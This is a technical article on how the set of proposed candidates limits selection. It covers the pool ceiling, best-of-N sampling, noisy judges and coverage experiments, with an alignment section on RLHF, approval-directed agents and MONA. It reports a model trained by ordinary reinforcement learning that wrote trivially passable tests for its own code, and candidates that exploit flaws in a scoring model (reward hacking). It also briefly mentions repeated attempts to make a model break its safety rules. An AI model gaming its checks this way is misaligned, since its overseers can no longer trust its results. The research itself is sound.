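# Selecting Among Proposed Actions: The Limits Set by the Candidate Pool

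## Choosing from a set of proposals: the basic limit

In many decisions, something proposes a set of possible actions and a chooser then picks one. A tenant visits six flats that a letting agent has selected and rents one. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes five programs for the same task, and a checker runs some tests and keeps the program that does best. The *candidate pool* is the set of options that reach the chooser. The *generator* is whatever proposes them, which may be a model, a person, a group or an institution. The *judge* is whatever scores, accepts or ranks them, such as a tenant, a voter, a test suite or a trained scoring model.

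The choice can never be better than the best candidate in the pool. A tenant with excellent taste still cannot rent a flat that the agent never showed. In *Smart Choices*, a handbook on decision making, John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa write that the chosen alternative "can be no better than the best of the lot" (quoted in a summary by Admired Leadership, 2024). This limit is obvious, but the decision theorist Tsoukiàs finds it strange how little attention his field has given it. Mainstream decision analysis concentrates on how to choose and mostly ignores where the alternatives come from.

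This neglect matters because people often miss good options when they work unaided. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people facing important personal decisions identified less than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they named. The best option could easily be among those they missed.

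### The inequality

Call the candidates c₁, …, c_N, write V(c) for the true value of a candidate, and let ĉ be the one the judge picks. The *pool ceiling* is M = max V(cᵢ), the true value of the best candidate in the pool. Since ĉ is itself one of the candidates,

V(ĉ) ≤ M.

The inequality holds however the judge works and however the candidates relate to one another. They may be independent draws, near-copies, or chosen by someone trying to steer the result. Because the inequality holds for every pool, it also holds on average over many pools.

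In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) state this limit for tasks where a candidate is either right, with value 1, or wrong, with value 0. A judge's accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems for which the pool contains at least one correct candidate. This share is called *coverage*, or pass@k for pools of k candidates. They note that a stronger judge can approach this ceiling, but only the generation of candidates can raise it.

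Computer scientists who study algorithm selection, the problem of picking the right solver for each input, have long used the same bound. They call it the "virtual best solver", an imaginary system that always runs whichever solver in the portfolio does best on each input. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) warns that published comparisons often set the best member of one family of methods against the best member of another without specifying a selector that could find those members in practice. The resulting scores, like pass@k, are upper bounds rather than measurements of a working system's performance.

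The inequality requires the judge to return a candidate unchanged. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, separates selection from repair for this reason. The bound applies to a critic that gives verdicts on candidates or chooses among them, but a critic that rewrites an answer is acting as a generator because it creates a new candidate. Some systems feed a judge's criticisms back into generation, and the bound then applies to the enlarged pool.

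Often the chooser can also reject every candidate. The *fallback* is the outcome in that case, such as the tenant staying in the old flat or the law remaining unchanged. With a fallback f, the outcome is worth at most the larger of M and V(f). Sometimes the fallback is already in the pool, so the ceiling is still M. This is the case in Hu's experiments, where a judge with no usable evidence returns the first candidate. A fallback from outside the pool can be better than every candidate in it, but it helps only if the judge rejects them all. Much therefore depends on the judge's *false-accept rate*, the probability that it accepts a wrong candidate.

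### Two sources of shortfall

Suppose the best possible action in some situation is worth 100, and a generator proposes five candidates, which a judge scores imperfectly.

| Candidate | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 75 |
| D | 20 | 30 |
| E | 62 | 50 |

The judge picks C, worth 55, and so falls 45 short of the best possible action. The pool ceiling is 70, the value of B. Of the 45 lost points, 30 went missing before the judge saw anything, because nobody proposed an action worth more than 70. The other 15 are the *selection gap*, the difference between the pool ceiling and the value of the candidate actually chosen. With V* for the value of the best possible action, the split is

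V* − V(ĉ) = (V* − M) + (M − V(ĉ)).

The first bracket is the generation shortfall and the second is the selection gap. A perfect judge would pick B, which would reduce the selection gap to zero but leave the generation shortfall at 30 points. No judge can reduce that shortfall while the pool stays fixed.

Adding a better candidate to the pool doesn't reduce the total loss if the judge doesn't select it. If we add a candidate F with a true value of 90 and a score of 65, the ceiling rises to 90 and the generation shortfall falls to 10. But the judge still prefers C, so the selection gap grows to 35 and the total loss stays at 45.

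If we add the fallback to the same example and give it a value of 60, a judge who rejects anything scoring below 80 ends up with 60, which is better than C but not better than B. If the fallback is worth 80, the same judge gets a better result than anything in the original pool would give.

*K2P* (2026) applies this split to a method that revises candidate prompts (written instructions for a language model) over several rounds and then deploys one. Its theorems bound the expected generation gap and the expected selection loss separately, then add the two bounds. This is valid even when the gap and the loss depend on each other, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Under the paper's assumptions, further rounds of revision shrink the generation gap to a set tolerance. Reducing the selection loss requires informative held-out evaluation data and a proxy score without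 too much bias.

The same accounting works for real systems when an official answer key supplies the true values. Tomihari and Ichikawa had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, write five programs for each of the 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. At least one of the five was correct for 88.91% of the problems. A judge built from the same model picked a correct program for 87.58%. Measured against a perfect score, the generation shortfall was therefore 11.09 percentage points, and the selection gap was 1.33.

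In Hu's experiments on the same benchmark, with a different generator, the pool stayed fixed and only the selection method changed. Coverage with five candidates was 84.07%. Taking the first candidate gave 72.33% correct, letting a language model choose gave 75.83%, and running the candidates against the problems' public tests gave 80.47%. The selection gap fell from 11.74 points to 8.24 and then to 3.60, while the generation shortfall stayed at 15.93 points.

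These two cases don't show that generation is usually the larger problem. Programming is relatively easy to judge because the code can be run, and a pool of five is small. The proportions also vary by task. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that all five candidates gave the same answer in 87.54% of pools, leaving a judge nothing to choose between, and the ceiling was only 3.03 points above the first answer.

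Much of the research concerns one version of the scheme, *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and returns the one the judge scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it with independent draws from one model and measure the generator with a *coverage coefficient*. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. If π is the generator's policy and π* is a better one, the coefficient is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π*. For example, if the better policy always gives one particular response, and the generator gives that response one time in fifty, the coefficient is 50. A large coefficient means poor coverage, so the generator rarely produces what the better policy would. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage, in a closely related sense, is enough for best-of-N to come close to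 the better policy when the judge scores by the true reward and N is large enough.

### Why the limit matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it relies on people judging behaviour rather than giving instructions, because people can often recognize good behaviour that they could not produce or specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A reward model learns to predict these comparisons, and the system trains to score well on the reward model. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. It would have been hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and even harder to demonstrate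 one in the robot's body.

Paul Christiano had proposed a more general scheme in 2014, the *approval-directed agent*. For each action it might take, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate that action after thinking it over, and it takes the one with the highest expected rating. Most designs for capable AI instead give the system a goal and let it find actions that achieve it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines V(a) as the extent to which the operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action, and has the agent pick the a that maximizes V(a). V is the overseer's judgment, which may differ from the true value. The scheme is attractive partly because, Christiano argued, an agent with a careless overseer will mostly just do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users.

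When the agent can run through every available action, as in a board game with a few dozen legal moves, the pool is the whole set of actions and the generation shortfall is zero. The quality of the choice then depends only on the overseer. But nobody can list all possible programs or business plans, so something has to propose a shortlist, and the overseer's approval ranks it. Christiano put the limit as the lesser of two abilities, the agent's and the overseer's, since an action has to look good to both. That is a sensible rule of thumb, though the split above is slightly less strict, because a poor judge with a uniformly good pool still ends up with a good action.

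Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. Their agent gets a separate reward for each step, which can include the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, but never the later outcome. The overseer doesn't need to be able to carry out the whole plan, because evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and executing one. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to a high total score, taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA-trained model avoided this and did better on separate, high-quality tests.

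Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer does not recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, its Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained on approval would probably never learn it. This kind of loss begins as a selection gap, because the agent proposes a good action and the judge cannot see its merit. Training then teaches the agent to stop proposing such actions. The loss becomes part of the generation shortfall, and better judging cannot recover it unless the generator also changes.

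Training is not a single choice from a fixed pool, because ratings change the system, which then produces new behaviour for people to rate. The backflip was learned this way, starting from clips of an untrained robot flailing at random. A judge who can grade partial progress can therefore improve what the system proposes. In the driving game Enduro, random exploration seldom gets a car past its rivals, but the human raters gave credit for any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent outperformed a standard learner that had the real score.

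Still, at each round the comparisons rank only what the system has just done. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines preferences between short stretches of the agent's own behaviour with demonstrations, which bring in human behaviour from outside. Judgments about an old pool also carry over badly to a new one. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleyed endlessly.

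The split is stricter when the recorded behaviour cannot grow. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies a system that learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, of which people can rate only a small part. For a simplified class of problems, it bounds the learned policy's shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the recorded data, so no choice of ratings changes it. The second reflects uncertainty about the reward in the situations the best policy would visit, and well-chosen ratings reduce it. Because the sum is an upper bound, the actual shortfall may be smaller than the first term.

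Several kinds of evidence bear on how large the two shortfalls are and what changes them. Mathematics can establish what holds for every judge or generator that meets stated conditions, including how fast the ceiling rises as the pool grows, but not how often real ones meet those conditions. Experiments on language models come closest to measuring both shortfalls directly, because researchers can keep the pool fixed and change the judge, or keep the judge and change the generator. But these experiments depend on tasks with checkable answers, where judging is probably easier than in the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

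Experiments with people can vary the menu at random to isolate a *menu effect*, a change in how people choose between two options caused by the other options on offer. For example, adding a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another, can draw choices to the first alternative. Such experiments often lack a true value to compare with, so they show that choices shift but not whether they get worse. Voting records include proposers with their own stakes and aims, which laboratory experiments mostly lack. But nobody assigned those agendas at random, and proposals that never came to a vote have no recorded votes, so any estimate of what the voters lost must rely on a model of what they wanted.

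## Theory: what more candidates and a better judge can gain

Adding candidates to a pool never lowers the quality of its best candidate. How much the best candidate improves depends on how the generator's candidates vary in quality, and how much of that improvement carries over to the final choice depends on the judge. A few simple models give exact formulas for both. They assume that the generator draws candidates independently and without regard to the judge, which is a poor assumption when the generator has aims of its own.

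### A perfect judge and graded quality

Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the judge always picks the best one. The expected value of the choice is then the expected pool ceiling,

E[M] = μ + σ·m_N,

where m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The maximum equals x when one of the N draws lands at x and the other N − 1 fall below it, so

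m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. Numerical integration gives about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws, which by symmetry is twice m_N: 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. The first ten draws therefore gain about one and a half standard deviations over a single draw, the next 90 gain about one more, and the next 900 add only 0.73.

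The same numbers show how many draws a weak generator needs to match a stronger one. Suppose the stronger generator has the same spread but a mean d standard deviations higher. The best of N weak candidates matches one strong candidate, on average, when m_N = d. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) show in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* that m_N is close to (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for N between 2 and 100 million. Solving for N gives the following figures.

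| Gap between the generators' means | Weak draws needed to match one strong draw |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | about 28 |
| 3 standard deviations | about 445 |
| 4 standard deviations | about 18,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | about 2 million |

Each further standard deviation multiplies the number of draws needed by a larger factor, first 16, then 40, then 110. The comparison also favors the weak generator, because the strong one draws only once. If the strong generator is two standard deviations better and also returns the best of ten draws, the weak one needs roughly 2,900 draws to match it.

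Increasing the candidates' spread raises the gain much more efficiently than adding candidates, because the gain is proportional to σ but depends on N only through m_N. If the weak generator's candidates varied twice as much, four draws would close a gap that now takes 28. Near-copies reduce the gain. Suppose every pair of candidates has correlation r. Each value is then the sum of a part that all the candidates share and an independent part with variance (1 − r)σ². Selection can exploit only the independent part, so the expected gain falls to √(1 − r)·σ·m_N, which is half its value for uncorrelated candidates when r = 0.75.

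*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected maximum of N normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln N), whether or not the draws are independent. For any positive δ, Jensen's inequality gives δ·E[max] ≤ ln E[exp(δ·max)]. Since exp(δ·max) is at most the sum of exp(δ·draw) over all N draws, and each term has an expectation of at most exp(δ²σ²/2), the right-hand side is at most ln N + δ²σ²/2. Setting δ = √(2 ln N)/σ gives the bound. For a thousand draws, the bound is 3.72 standard deviations, while the expected maximum of independent draws is 3.24. Squaring the number of draws raises the bound by only 41%.

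All of this depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make very good candidates extremely rare. Other distributions give very different results. The next table shows the expected best of N independent draws, in standard deviations above the generator's mean, for four distributions: uniform (which has a hard upper limit), normal, exponential, and a Pareto distribution whose upper-tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the value.

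| N | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

Closing a gap of four standard deviations takes about 18,000 draws from a normal generator, 83 from the exponential and 49 from the Pareto. The uniform generator can't close even a gap of two, because its best possible candidate is only 1.73 standard deviations above its mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports a similar contrast from simulation, where the best of 10,000 draws averaged 3.85 for a standard normal and about 49.7 for a log-normal (the distribution of eˣ when x is a standard normal). So whether heavy sampling can replace a better generator depends largely on the upper tail, the part of a distribution that a small sample reveals least about.

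### A noisy judge

Real judges see a score rather than the true value. The standard model makes the score S and the true value V jointly normal with correlation ρ, independently for each candidate. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses such pairs to study repeated choices among options whose rewards the chooser has to learn. If we scale S to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can write

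V = μ + ρσS + σ√(1 − ρ²)·e,

where e is random noise with mean zero that is independent of S. The judge picks the candidate with the highest S, whose expected value is m_N. It never sees e, so the noise in the chosen candidate still averages zero. Hence

E[V(ĉ)] = μ + ρ·σ·m_N.

The expected gain from selection is the perfect judge's gain multiplied by the correlation ρ. Since the ceiling is μ + σ·m_N, the expected selection gap is (1 − ρ)·σ·m_N. This gap widens as the pool grows, even though the chosen action also gets better on average.

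A weak generator now matches one draw from a strong generator when ρ·m_N = d, so a poor judge has the same effect as a larger gap between the generators. With a perfect judge, closing a gap of two standard deviations takes about 28 draws. If the correlation falls to 0.5, m_N has to reach 4 instead of 2, which takes about 18,000 draws. Closing a gap of three standard deviations with that judge would take nearly 600 million. With ten candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 gains as much as increasing the number of candidates to about 90 with the original judge.

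The correlation also depends on the candidates, so a judge that works well on a varied pool may be of little use on a narrow one. Suppose the judge's score is the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation η. Then ρ = σ/√(σ² + η²), which falls as the candidates become more alike. If η equals σ, ρ is 0.71. Halving σ while the judge stays the same lowers ρ to 0.45, and the gain from selection falls by more than two-thirds because both ρ and σ have shrunk.

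A noisy judge also seldom finds the best candidate in a large pool. In the simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the judge needs a correlation of about 0.78 to pick the true best of ten candidates half the time, and about 0.91 to do the same with a hundred. For any correlation below 1, the probability of picking the best candidate approaches zero as the pool grows. The average value of the chosen candidate still rises, so this matters mainly when only the very best will do.

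The formula rests on one strong assumption, that the average true value rises linearly with the judge's score, even at the highest scores. Under that assumption, and with any positive correlation, more candidates always help on average. The assumption fails for judges that are unreliable at the top of their range, and the results are then much worse than the formula predicts.

### Right-or-wrong tasks

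Many tasks have no degrees of quality, or none that matter: a proof is valid or it isn't. Let p be the probability that one draw is correct on a given problem. If the draws are independent, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the coverage on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01, a hundred draws give 63% coverage and three hundred give 95%. When p is small, the number of draws needed for a given coverage is roughly proportional to 1/p. This trade-off between more draws and a better generator looks milder than the one for graded quality, but it can come from the same arithmetic. If "correct" means exceeding some threshold on a normal scale of quality, then moving the generator's mean from two to three standard deviations below the threshold cuts p by a factor of 17, and moving it from three to four cuts p by a further factor of 43.

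Researchers usually report coverage averaged over a set of problems, each with its own p. This average is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for pools of two or more candidates, any variation in p makes average coverage lower than the value calculated from the average p, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p. The difference can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small Llama model with an average solve rate of 27% on the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage in ten tries would be 96%, but the measured solve rates imply 61%.

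The spread also changes the shape of the curve. On each problem the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, but the problems still unsolved after N draws are mostly those with p below about 1/N. How fast the average failure rate falls therefore depends on how many very hard problems there are. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N, which is 1/(N + 1). After ten draws, 9% of the problems remain unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every problem had p = 0.5, the same average.

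More generally, when p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of shapes between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β, Bay and Yearick show that the failure rate approaches

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

for large N, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This is a power law in N. Its exponent depends on α, which controls how thickly the problems crowd towards p = 0. With α = 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many draws, and halving it again takes another ten times.

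Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove the connection in both directions. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), then the negative logarithm of average coverage, which is close to the failure rate once coverage is high, falls like N^(−b). Conversely, under mild regularity conditions, a power law with exponent b requires a density of that form. They also explain why repeated attempts to make one Llama model break its safety rules succeeded faster than any power law. Every prompt in the test worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there weren't many nearly impossible prompts to slow the average down.

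If some problems have p = 0, average coverage converges to 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems that the generator never solves. A language model's p may never be exactly 0, since models usually give almost any text some tiny probability, but no practical number of samples could distinguish p = 10⁻¹² from p = 0. Extending a measured power law far beyond the data is therefore risky, because a curve that converges to 90% looks the same for a while as one that converges to 100%.

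### A judge that accepts or rejects

A working system has to return one candidate, and its judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false-accept rate, and the system returns a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the judge accepts none. For a single draw, the chance that it is both correct and accepted is

a = t·p,

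and the chance that the judge accepts it at all is

s = t·p + f·(1 − p).

The judge accepts at least one of the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar derives,

success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor goes to 1 and success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*. The formula assumes that, on a given problem, the candidates and the judge's verdicts on them are independent from one candidate to the next. Returning nothing counts as a failure.

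The next table compares coverage with success for two generators, one that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 1% of the time. In both cases, a fairly good judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones.

| Draws | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 67% | 63% | 15% |
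| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% | 15% |

With the stronger generator, a = 0.09 and s = 0.135, so the ceiling is about 0.67. With the weaker one, a = 0.009 and s = 0.0585, so the ceiling is about 0.15. For both generators, almost every sufficiently large pool contains a correct candidate. But the weaker one produces 99 wrong candidates for every correct one, and at a 5% false-accept rate the judge accepts, on average, about five wrong candidates for every 0.9 correct ones.

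The same judge adds 57 percentage points to the stronger generator's success rate but only 14 to the weaker one's. For both generators, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the original odds multiplied by t/f, which is 18. The weaker generator's success rate even rises by a larger factor, 15 compared with 7. But a user who needs a right answer two times in three cannot get that from the weaker generator with this judge, even by drawing more candidates. The false-accept rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

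Asking the judge again about the same candidate helps if its errors are independent. Often they aren't, because a judge that accepts a plausible wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Iyengar proves that a majority vote over several calls lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it raises the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate. Suppose the judge accepts each correct candidate 90% of the time, and accepts a third of the wrong candidates 60% of the time and the rest never. One call gives a false-accept rate of 20%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts every correct candidate, but it also accepts that entire third of the wrong ones, so the false-accept rate rises to 33%. For a generator that is right half the time, the ceiling falls from 82% to 75%.

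Voting has a similar weakness. It selects the answer that appears most often among the candidates, which with enough draws is the generator's most common answer. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer has probability 0.4, more draws move coverage toward 1 and the vote's chance of success toward 0. Bay and Yearick show that the vote's accuracy across a set of problems therefore levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, and may decline as it approaches that level.

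An exact checker removes the precision ceiling, but it may be expensive, like a full suite of hidden tests or a formal proof. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study the use of a cheap, noisy score to decide which candidates deserve an exact check. When the distribution of scores and the chance of success at each score are known, the cheapest policy is a threshold: check a candidate if its chance of being correct exceeds τ, and otherwise discard it and draw again. With g the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, v the cost of a check, and h the chance of success at a candidate's score, τ solves

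v·E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ·g,

and the expected total cost of finding a correct candidate is v/τ.

Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being correct, while the rest have a 1% chance. The equation gives τ = 0.25, so the policy checks only the high scorers and uses 40 units on average per correct answer. Checking everything would take about 186. Using the noisy score only to choose which candidates to check therefore cuts the effort by more than three-quarters. In practice nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but Dughmi and colleagues give a policy that learns as it goes. Its effort stays within a constant factor of the optimum, provided that higher scores never mean a lower chance of success. The proof gives a factor of 154, which is loose. They also prove that some assumption of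 this kind is necessary, because if scores can relate to correctness in any way, a policy that has to discover the relation can need far more effort than one that knows it.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

The accept/reject and noisy-judge formulas never decline as N grows. Best-of-N with a real scoring model can decline, because it always takes the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar shows that on right-or-wrong tasks, the success rate of best-of-N converges to the share of correct candidates at the top of the score range, whatever the judge's accuracy at lower scores.

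For example, suppose a generator is right 10% of the time. The judge scores every correct candidate 0.99 and almost every wrong one 0, but one candidate in a thousand is a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the judge and scores 1. The judge is excellent by ordinary standards, with a correlation between score and truth of 0.994. Best-of-N succeeds when the pool contains a correct candidate and no exploit, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N. This probability is 65% for 10 draws and peaks at 95% for 44, then falls to 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. The ceiling hasn't fallen, because the correct candidates are still in the pool, but the extra draws make it more likely that the pool also contains an exploit that outscores them. This is called *over-optimization* or reward hacking.

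Huang and colleagues work out how bad this can get. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, and the judge's error ε is the square root of its average squared error on the generator's own responses. The *regret* is how much less the chosen response earns, on average, than a better policy would. The coverage coefficient, C, links the judge's error to the regret. The judge's accuracy is known only for responses that the generator usually gives, but the better policy may prefer responses that the generator seldom gives. The judge's average error on the better policy's responses can be found by reweighting the generator's responses by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, π*/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most ε√C. If C is 50, a judge with an ε of 0.1 could be off by up to about 0.7 on average on the better policy's responses.

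Their lower bound shows that no selection method avoids this problem. For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value the generator allows, some combination of true reward, judge and better policy, with judge error at most ε and coefficient at most C, gives a regret of at least ¼·ε√C. With the same numbers, the bound is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many candidates the method draws. This is the worst case, where the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm, and regret will be lower on many real tasks. Still, a judge's good average accuracy on typical responses can't guarantee good choices when the generator rarely produces what a better policy would.

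For best-of-N itself, they prove an upper bound on regret with two parts. Leaving out constants, it is

R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N,

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first part shrinks as the pool grows, because good responses become more likely to turn up. The second part grows. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as the generator does, so the reweighting argument now allows an error of up to ε√N. In the example of the exploited judge, ε is about 0.03, and ε√N reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at a thousand draws.

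Huang and colleagues also prove that performance can fall as N grows, which a rising upper bound alone doesn't show. On some tasks with good coverage, best-of-N has regret of about ε√N. Even with the best N, its worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all methods shrinks as ε. Cutting the judge's error to an eighth would therefore cut this regret to a quarter rather than an eighth. This is because N has to be large to find good responses and small to avoid the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N is nearly optimal when the better policy never makes any response much more likely than the generator does, but this condition is far stricter than requiring the ratio of the two probabilities to be small on average.

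Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims to return each response y with probability

π(y)·max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In practice the algorithm draws N responses to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each one at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. A response with a slightly higher score gets only a slightly higher weight, so a rare exploit stays rare. No response becomes more than R/β times as likely as it was under the generator, and drawing more candidates doesn't change that limit.

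In the example, β = 0.01 puts the cut-off at about 0.89. Correct candidates score 0.10 above it and exploits 0.11, but correct candidates are a hundred times as common, so the method returns a correct one about 99% of the time, even with unlimited draws. When β is close to ε/√C, as in the example, Huang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order ε√C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Usually ε and C are unknown, so β has to be tuned, as N does. The advantage of tuning β instead of N is that, for a fixed β, the guarantee holds for any sufficiently large number of draws.

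Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, has since partly defended best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that open-ended tasks such as dialogue may have no meaningful numerical reward, only comparisons between pairs of responses. They therefore measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the generator, and measure the judge by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and pessimism can do much worse. They add that tuned best-of-N mostly did better than pessimism in the earlier paper's experiments, in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

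The right measure depends on the task. Win rate ignores the shape of the tails, since with a perfect judge the best of N candidates beats a fresh draw with probability N/(N + 1) for any continuous distribution of quality. Win rate seems reasonable for choosing between chat replies, but it is a poor guide when one action in a thousand does serious damage, because a disaster and a slightly clumsy answer each count as one loss.

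The two analyses agree that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than pessimism, which is to draw many candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M by score, with M fixed in advance. In the example of the exploited judge, a random pick from the top tenth is correct 99% of the time, and drawing more candidates only brings the accuracy closer to that figure.

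How cautious the selection should be may also depend on the prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) relates it to the distribution of the judge's scores. When few candidates score near the maximum, a greedy rule close to best-of-N has the better regret bound, since a cautious rule would seldom return the rare good candidate. When many candidates score near the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, a cautious rule has the better bound, because the judge's errors can outweigh the small differences in score. The paper's method estimates the tail from the scores for each prompt and adjusts the rule accordingly. A better bound does not mean that a rule will do better on a particular prompt. A heavy tail in the scores also differs from a heavy tail in true quality, which makes extra draws more valuable if the judge can recognize the best of them.

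## Model experiments: drawing more candidates from one generator

Researchers can see both shortfalls in a real system by sampling many times from one fixed model and scoring each pool twice. The first score comes from a perfect selector, which uses the official answers and so achieves the pool's full coverage. The second comes from a selector that doesn't have access to those answers.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

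Most later work builds on the experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used five tasks. GSM8K and the harder MATH consist of mathematical word problems. MiniF2F requires proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker accepts only valid ones. CodeContests requires programs that pass hidden tests, and SWE-bench Lite requires fixes to real faults in open-source software, which the project's own tests check. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, set up as an agent that could browse and edit files, made 250 attempts at each SWE-bench issue.

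One large sample gives the coverage for every smaller pool. If C of N attempts at a problem are correct, a random pool of k of them contains at least one correct attempt with probability

1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k),

and averaging over problems gives pass@k. For example, with 10 correct attempts out of 10,000, a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The weakest models gained most in relative terms. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Extra attempts could also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

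The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The pool ceiling was zero, so even a perfect judge choosing from all 10,000 candidates would score zero. Success may still have been possible, because a model that solves a problem once in 3,300 tries would fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

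For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues fit the logarithm of coverage with a power law in the number of attempts. Models from the same family had similarly shaped coverage curves, shifted sideways when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. So if a strong model needs ten times as many attempts to get from one level of coverage to another, a weaker model in the same family also needs roughly ten times as many, but starts from a larger number of attempts.

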